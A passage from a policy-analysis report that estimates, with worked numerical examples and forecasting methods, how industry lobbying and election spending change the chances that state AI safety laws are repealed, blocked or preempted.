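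AI was a prominent issue in 2026. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) connects the results to anger about data centers, which people could oppose without having heard of a super PAC. Sledge's account even suggests that public anger influenced the spending, leading the networks to cut back.

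Industry election spending could plausibly backfire, but this is unproven. Polls taken before and after the advertisements began, in similar districts with and without heavy AI spending, would provide better evidence. Anger about data centers does not necessarily protect a law on incident reporting, though it may make legislators less willing to be seen helping AI companies.

Public anger that would have existed without the induced spending belongs in the base probability, P₀. Only anger caused by that spending belongs in r, which can then fall below 1. Backlash in the form of donations to the other side is counter-spending, so the analyst should not count it again as backfire.

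Replacing negative effects with zero biases the estimate upward. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the spending multiplies the odds of preemption by 1.05 and a 30% chance that it multiplies them by 0.9. If the base probability is 10%, the spending raises it by an average of 0.04 percentage points. An analyst who replaced the negative effect with zero would get 0.31 points, more than seven times as much.

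In the middle case for the RAISE Act, the law induced $4.5 million of spending, all of it against Bores. Replacing him with Lasher barely changes the chance of preemption, so the estimate depends on whether the attack frightened or provoked other legislators. A reasonable range for r, based on judgment rather than measurement, is 0.9 to 1.1, with a central value of 1.01. With a base probability of 10%, these values imply a 9.1% to 10.9% chance of preemption, with a central estimate of 10.1%.

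## Combining the estimates into a probability: a worked example

Suppose a state enacts an AI safety law, and companies then spend $100 million lobbying to repeal it. All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of repeal within five years without the induced spending (P₀) | 10% |
| Induced spending | $100 million, all on lobbying for one repeal bill |
| Groups sharing that money | One, or ten with separate interests |
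| Counter-spending by the law's supporters | $50 million, from one group |
| Governor's position | Neutral |

The 10% is higher than the 1% to 5% suggested earlier for repeal of New York's RAISE Act, so it fits a law with weaker support. The $100 million is more than twice what the Leading the Future network spent on the 2026 elections.

### What each study implies for repeal

Kang's formula uses dollar amounts directly. If one group spends $100 million, it adds 0.0014 to the repeal side, so the chance of repeal is (0.10 + 0.0014)/1.0014, or 10.1%. If ten groups spend $10 million each, they add 0.0070 in total, and the chance is 10.6%.

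The other two studies report odds ratios. To apply one to a 10% chance, the analyst converts the 10% to odds of 0.111, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

| Estimate | Odds ratio | Chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Kang, one group | 1.01 | 10.1% |
| Kang, ten groups | 1.07 | 10.6% |
| 98 issues, challengers after four years | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| Waxman-Markey, inverted | 1.7 | 15.8% |
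| 98 issues, challengers after two years | 2.3 | 20.3% |

The Waxman-Markey figure needs the most caution. The 1.7 is the ratio for blocking the bill, found by inverting the ratio for passing it. Using it for repeal assumes that companies are as good at overturning a law as at stopping a bill, which the evidence on status quo bias contradicts. The ratio also reflects more than $700 million of lobbying by both sides.

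The two ratios from the study of 98 lobbying issues are not tied to any sum of money, so using them here assumes that $100 million would buy the whole move from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resource advantage. With the smaller coefficient in Baumgartner's slides, the two-year ratio would be about 1.9 and the chance of repeal 17%.

### What they imply for a proposed rule

Now suppose the rule is still a bill with a 50% chance of passing, and companies spend the $100 million to block it. They are defending the status quo this time, so the analyst uses Kang's coefficient for opponents and the 98-issue ratio for defenders.

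| Estimate | Odds ratio for blocking | Chance that the bill passes |
|---|---|---|
| Kang, one group | 1.07 | 48.4% |
| Kang, ten groups | 1.17 in the divisor, 1.34 in odds | 42.7% |
| Waxman-Markey | 1.7 | 37.2% |
| 98 issues, defenders after two years | 4.9 | 16.8% |

The last figure, 17%, assumes a very large shift in resources. The two percentiles are about 1.3 points apart on the study's resource index. To move that far, a side would have to gain about 1.3 standard deviations relative to its opponents on all ten of the index's measures, or about 13 standard deviations on lobbying spending alone. The industry would have to go from weaker than most sides to stronger than most in nearly every respect, which money alone may not achieve within one legislative session.

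### Weighting the estimates by fit

The analyst can weight each estimate by how closely its study matches the case, since a simple average would give the least suitable estimates as much influence as the best ones. The match depends mainly on whether the companies were challengers or defenders, whether the study measured dollars, how large the sums were, and how long the contest lasted.

None of the studies fits this example well. All three cover the federal government, and Kang warns against generalising from energy policy in 2007–2008 to other issues or other Congresses. A state legislature is smaller than Congress, and fewer groups lobby it, so $100 million might have more effect there.

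For repeal, Kang's estimates get the most weight because they separate a bill's supporters from its opponents and use dollar amounts as an input. The single-group version gets more weight than the ten-group version because AI companies and their investors have similar interests. The four-year ratio comes next because it covers challengers over nearly the right period. The Waxman-Markey and two-year ratios get a combined 15% of the weight.

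For blocking, Waxman-Markey is a better match because it was a major bill with a roughly even chance of passing, so its weight rises to 25%. The blocking estimate omits the four-year ratio because a bill usually has to pass within one session.

| Estimate | Weight for repeal | Weight for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Kang, one group | 40% | 40% |
| Kang, ten groups | 20% | 25% |
| 98 issues, four years | 25% | – |
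| Waxman-Markey | 10% | 25% |
| 98 issues, two years | 5% | 10% |
| **Weighted result** | **11.5% chance of repeal** | **41.0% chance of passing** |

These weights are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones. The calculation averages probabilities rather than odds ratios because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

The $100 million raises the chance of repeal by 1.5 percentage points and lowers the chance of passing by 9 points. Nearly three quarters of the 1.5 points comes from two estimates with a combined weight of only 15%. The weighted median is 0.6 points, so the analyst's best guess is that the money has very little effect, with a small chance that it has a large one. The 1.5-point average is the right figure for calculating expected loss because it includes that small chance.

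### Adding counter-spending

The supporters' $50 million has to enter each estimate differently:

- **Kang:** the supporters of the law are opponents of the repeal bill, so their money goes into the formula's other sum.
- **98 issues:** the study subtracts opponents' resources from a side's own, so $50 million of counter-spending cancels half the move that $100 million was assumed to buy. The new odds ratio is the square root of the old one.
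- **Waxman-Markey:** the ratio is already net of spending by both sides, so it does not change.

| Estimate | Repeal, with counter-spending | Passing, with counter-spending |
|---|---|---|
| Kang, one group | 9.9% | 48.5% |
| Kang, ten groups | 10.4% | 42.8% |
| 98 issues, four years | 10.4% | – |
| Waxman-Markey | 15.8% | 37.2% |
| 98 issues, two years | 14.4% | 31.0% |
| **Weighted result** | **10.9%** | **42.5%** |

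In the first row, the chance of repeal falls below the 10% base. This is because Kang's main formula gives a bill's opponents, here the law's defenders, such a large advantage that the defence provoked by the repeal campaign outweighs the campaign itself. The alternative formula, which lacks that advantage, gives 10.04%. It is safer to conclude that the two sides' spending roughly cancels out than that a repeal campaign would protect the law.

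### Adding elections

Suppose companies move $20 million of the $100 million into state legislative races. In Kang's formula, $80 million of lobbying by one group has 94% of the effect of $100 million, so the analyst can leave the lobbying estimates unchanged with little error. None of the three studies counts independent election spending, so the analyst can add its effect without counting it twice. The example leaves out any extra access to officials gained through election spending, which the lobbying estimates may already include.

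The analyst makes two additions:

1. **Replacing legislators.** Assume the money raises the preferred candidate's chance of winning by 5 points in each of ten races, that each preferred candidate is 10 points likelier than the opponent to vote for repeal, and that one vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result. The chance of repeal rises by 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.05 points.
2. **Frightening or provoking the rest.** Assume this multiplies the odds of repeal by 1.02, with a range of 0.9 to 1.2. The upper end is higher than the 1.1 suggested for the campaign against Alex Bores because the legislators under attack would be the ones voting on repeal.

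Applying the factor of 1.02 raises the chance of repeal from 10.9% to 11.1%, and the ten races raise it to 11.2%. The induced spending therefore adds 1.2 percentage points in total in the central case.

Combining Kang's single-group estimate with the election factor of 0.9 gives 9%, the low end of the range. The Waxman-Markey estimate and a factor of 1.2 give 18%, the high end. As a check, the four-year ratio for challengers, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.9 after correction for bias, gives 6% to 17%. A fair summary is about 11%, probably between 9% and 18%, compared with 10% without the spending.

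Applying the same election factor of 1.02 to the proposed rule gives a 42% chance of passing, with a range of 33% to 51% calculated the same way. Studies of blocking probably understate the effect of money, so the effect estimated here is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how many percentage points the induced spending adds to the chance of repeal when one input is changed at a time. In the central case, it adds 1.2 points.

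| Input | Lower-effect value | Points added | Higher-effect value | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election factor | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Combined weight on Waxman-Markey and the two-year ratio | 0% | 0.4 | 30% | 2.0 |
| Base probability | 2% | 0.5 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Counter-spending | $100 million | 0.8 | None | 1.7 |
| Induced spending, with half as much counter-spending | $50 million | 1.0 | $200 million | 1.6 |
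| Groups in Kang's formula | All one | 1.1 | All ten | 1.4 |

The election factor matters most but has the least evidence behind it. Quadrupling campaign spending from $50 million to $200 million adds only 0.6 points, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because the Waxman-Markey ratio cannot be scaled to a different sum. An analyst with limited time should therefore study how legislators react to attacks before refining the spending total.

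Another check is to use the ten alternative sets of estimates in Kang's robustness tests. With one group spending $100 million, they give a chance of repeal between 10.0% and 11.2%. With ten groups, the range is 10.1% to 15.7%.

The two highest figures come from a version that merges related policies into larger groups. This version may suit this case better than the main one, because a safety law contains several related duties and a repeal bill would remove them together. With ten groups, the merged version gives a 15.7% chance of repeal and a 37.4% chance that the proposed rule passes, almost the same as the Waxman-Markey figures. Using it for both Kang rows would double the central estimate, from 1.2 points to 2.4.

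#### A change of governor

All of these effects are small compared with a change in the governor's position. In the 98-issue study, a president who defended existing policy cut challengers' odds to about a fifth, and one who pushed for change multiplied the odds against existing policy by about 18. If governors have the same influence over state laws, the results are:

| Governor's position | Chance of repeal without the induced spending | Points added by the spending |
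|---|---|---|
| Defends the law | 2% | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 10% | 1.2 |
| Seeks repeal | 67% | 1.2 |

The 67% is probably too high, since it rests on only 12 federal issues, but even a much smaller effect would outweigh the lobbying.

The companies' money might therefore be most dangerous in the governor's race. Suppose the race is tied between a candidate who would defend the law and one who would seek repeal. If $20 million of advertising gained the pro-repeal candidate 0.13 points of vote share, the average effect in general-election experiments, it would raise that candidate's chance of winning by 1.3 points. The chance of repeal would rise by 0.013 × 65, or about 0.8 points. In the central case, lobbying, legislative races and fear together add only 1.2 points.

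### When the win stops being worthwhile

Meng and Rode calculated the expected loss from lobbying by multiplying their 13 percentage points by $467 billion, an earlier estimate of the worldwide social cost of the bill's failure. The result was about $60 billion (Gabbatiss describes the steps). The same multiplication works for an AI safety law, but nobody has a comparable estimate of what such a law is worth, so the analyst can use relative values instead.

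Let the law be worth 100 units if it lasts the full five years. Its expected value is 90 units without the induced spending and 88.8 with it, so the spending lowers it by 1.2 units.

The law may also make other rules harder to pass. Suppose it provokes companies to spend a further $100 million against a similar bill in another state, lowering that bill's chance of passing from 50% to 42%. If the second bill is also worth 100 units, the expected loss is 8 units, nearly seven times the loss on the original law, so an estimate that counts only the risk of repeal would miss most of the total loss.

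The increase in the chance of reversal at which the win stops being worthwhile is

Δ* = (1 − P₀) − (L + C)/V

- V is the value of the law if it lasts.
- L is the expected loss on other rules.
- C is the cost of the campaign and of counter-spending, measured by the other good that the money could have done.

With L at 8 units and C assumed to be 10, Δ* is 0.90 − 0.18, or 72 percentage points. The central estimate of 1.2 points is far below that. If L and C were both zero, Δ* would be 90 points, enough to make reversal certain. The risk of repeal cannot by itself make passing the law a mistake, because repeal only returns the state to where it started.

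Federal preemption is more dangerous because it could remove several states' laws at once. If W is the combined value of the other laws at risk, and δ is the increase in the chance of preemption, the break-even point is

δ* = ((1 − P₁)V − L − C)/(V + W)

With three other laws worth 100 units each, δ* is (88.8 − 8 − 10)/400, or about 18 percentage points. That is still far more than the lobbying estimates suggest $100 million could achieve. If preemption also stopped states from passing new laws, W would have to include the expected value of those laws, which would lower the threshold.

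The answer changes for a weak law that provokes a strong reaction. Suppose the law is worth only 10 units, while the other laws and the second state's bill are still worth 100 each. The law's expected value with the spending is 8.9 units, and the damage to the second bill subtracts 8. Even if the campaign cost nothing, a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of preemption would cancel the remaining 0.9 units. The risk of provoking the industry therefore matters most to advocates when the law itself would achieve little.

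A law's supporters could also offer concessions to reduce the opposition. Meng and Rode suggest giving free emission permits to the companies most likely to fight a climate bill. For an AI law, suppose an exemption would reduce the law's value by 5% and halve the opposition's spending. In Kang's formula, halving one group's spending reduces the effect of that spending by only 18%. If the same were true of the combined estimate, the exemption would gain about 1.7 units and lose 4.4. A concession is more likely to be worthwhile if it persuades some companies to stop opposing the law or to support it.

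### Writing forecasts that can be scored

An estimate like 11.2% is useful only if the analyst can later check whether estimates made this way are accurate. That requires a written forecast with a date, an exact event and a probability, such as "There is an 11% chance that, before 1 January 2032, the legislature will repeal the duty to publish safety plans."

Public forecasting sites have already posted questions like this. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asks whether a court will stop California from enforcing any part of its frontier AI law. A ruling against one minor clause would count, so the event is much broader than reversal. A companion question, *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal* (2025), asks the same about the RAISE Act. Its deadline comes about seven weeks before the act's duties begin,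 so a "no" would be weak evidence of whether the law will survive once companies have to obey it.

Two questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, show how much the definition of the outcome matters. *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* counts a federal law that merely penalises states for regulating AI, or that preempts only some kinds of AI regulation. *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028* requires an enacted statute and excludes executive orders, agency rules and court decisions. It also resolves "no" if California repeals or materially alters SB 53 first. Advocates of the law would also count repeal as a reversal, so the market's probability would understate the total risk.

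#### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Manifold question on federal preemption stood at 38% in November 2025 and 24% in March 2026. If no federal preemption law passes by 3 January 2027, these forecasts will score 0.144 and 0.058.

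A forecast can score well because the question was easy. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, the final crowd forecast gave a 1% chance that Congress would substantively regulate AI before 2026. Congress did not, and the forecast scored 0.0001. A forecast based only on how rarely Congress passes major laws would have scored almost as well, so analysts should compare their scores with that baseline.

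Compound predictions are hard to score. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* examines a prediction that President Trump would ban state AI legislation by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. The order he issued in December 2025 created a task force to sue states rather than banning their laws, and it exempted laws on child safety, data centre permits and government procurement. Separate forecasts of the order, its contents and the court's ruling would each have a clear answer.

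#### Testing the steps as well as the result

Scoring cannot directly test the 1.2 percentage points attributed to the spending. Even with 2,500 similar laws, an analyst would have only about an even chance of distinguishing an 11.2% repeal rate from a 10% one. The analyst should therefore also forecast the quantities used in the calculation, such as how much companies will spend, how much supporters will spend in response, and how many attacked legislators will change their position.

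Analysts can use Kang's data to forecast one of those steps, whether a repeal bill reaches the floor. All 45 enacted energy policies reached the floor of at least one chamber, as did 106 of the 493 that failed. If repeal bills reach the floor at similar rates, an 11.2% chance of repeal implies about a 30% chance that a repeal bill will reach the floor. If analysts forecast about 30% for each of ten states and repeal bills reach the floor in eight, their estimates of the chance of repeal are probably too low.

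### What should change the estimate

Analysts should decide in advance which events would change their estimate, so that they neither ignore bad news nor overreact to headlines.

| Event | Revision |
|---|---|
| A repeal bill reaches the floor | Raise the chance of repeal from 11% to about 37%, using Kang's figures |
| Two years pass without repeal | Lower the chance for the remaining three years to about 7%, assuming constant risk |
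| A new governor defends the law or seeks its repeal | Recalculate the base probability |
| Supporters stop funding the law's defence | Set counter-spending to zero |
| Legislators drop AI bills after an attack on a colleague | Raise the election factor |
| Congress advances a bill that preempts state laws | Recalculate the expected loss on every state's law |

Each event should change only the input it affects. For example, the Democrats' victory in Congress in the 2026 midterms, which Smith describes, is a reason to lower the base probability of preemption without a comparable federal duty, while the super PACs' losses in those elections are a separate reason to lower the election factor. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress came from legislators' fear of their dominance, which the results have weakened, and the same may be true of the AI groups. But the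 factor should not fall too far, because crypto groups did better in competitive primaries and runoffs, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent backed winners.

New research can also change the weights. If the follow-up to the 98-issue study by Pfaff and colleagues shows that business groups have steadily gained ground over 20 years, the four-year ratio of 1.1 is probably too low for long contests. If it shows that the original winners have mostly kept what they won, enacted laws may be safer than the 10% base probability implies.
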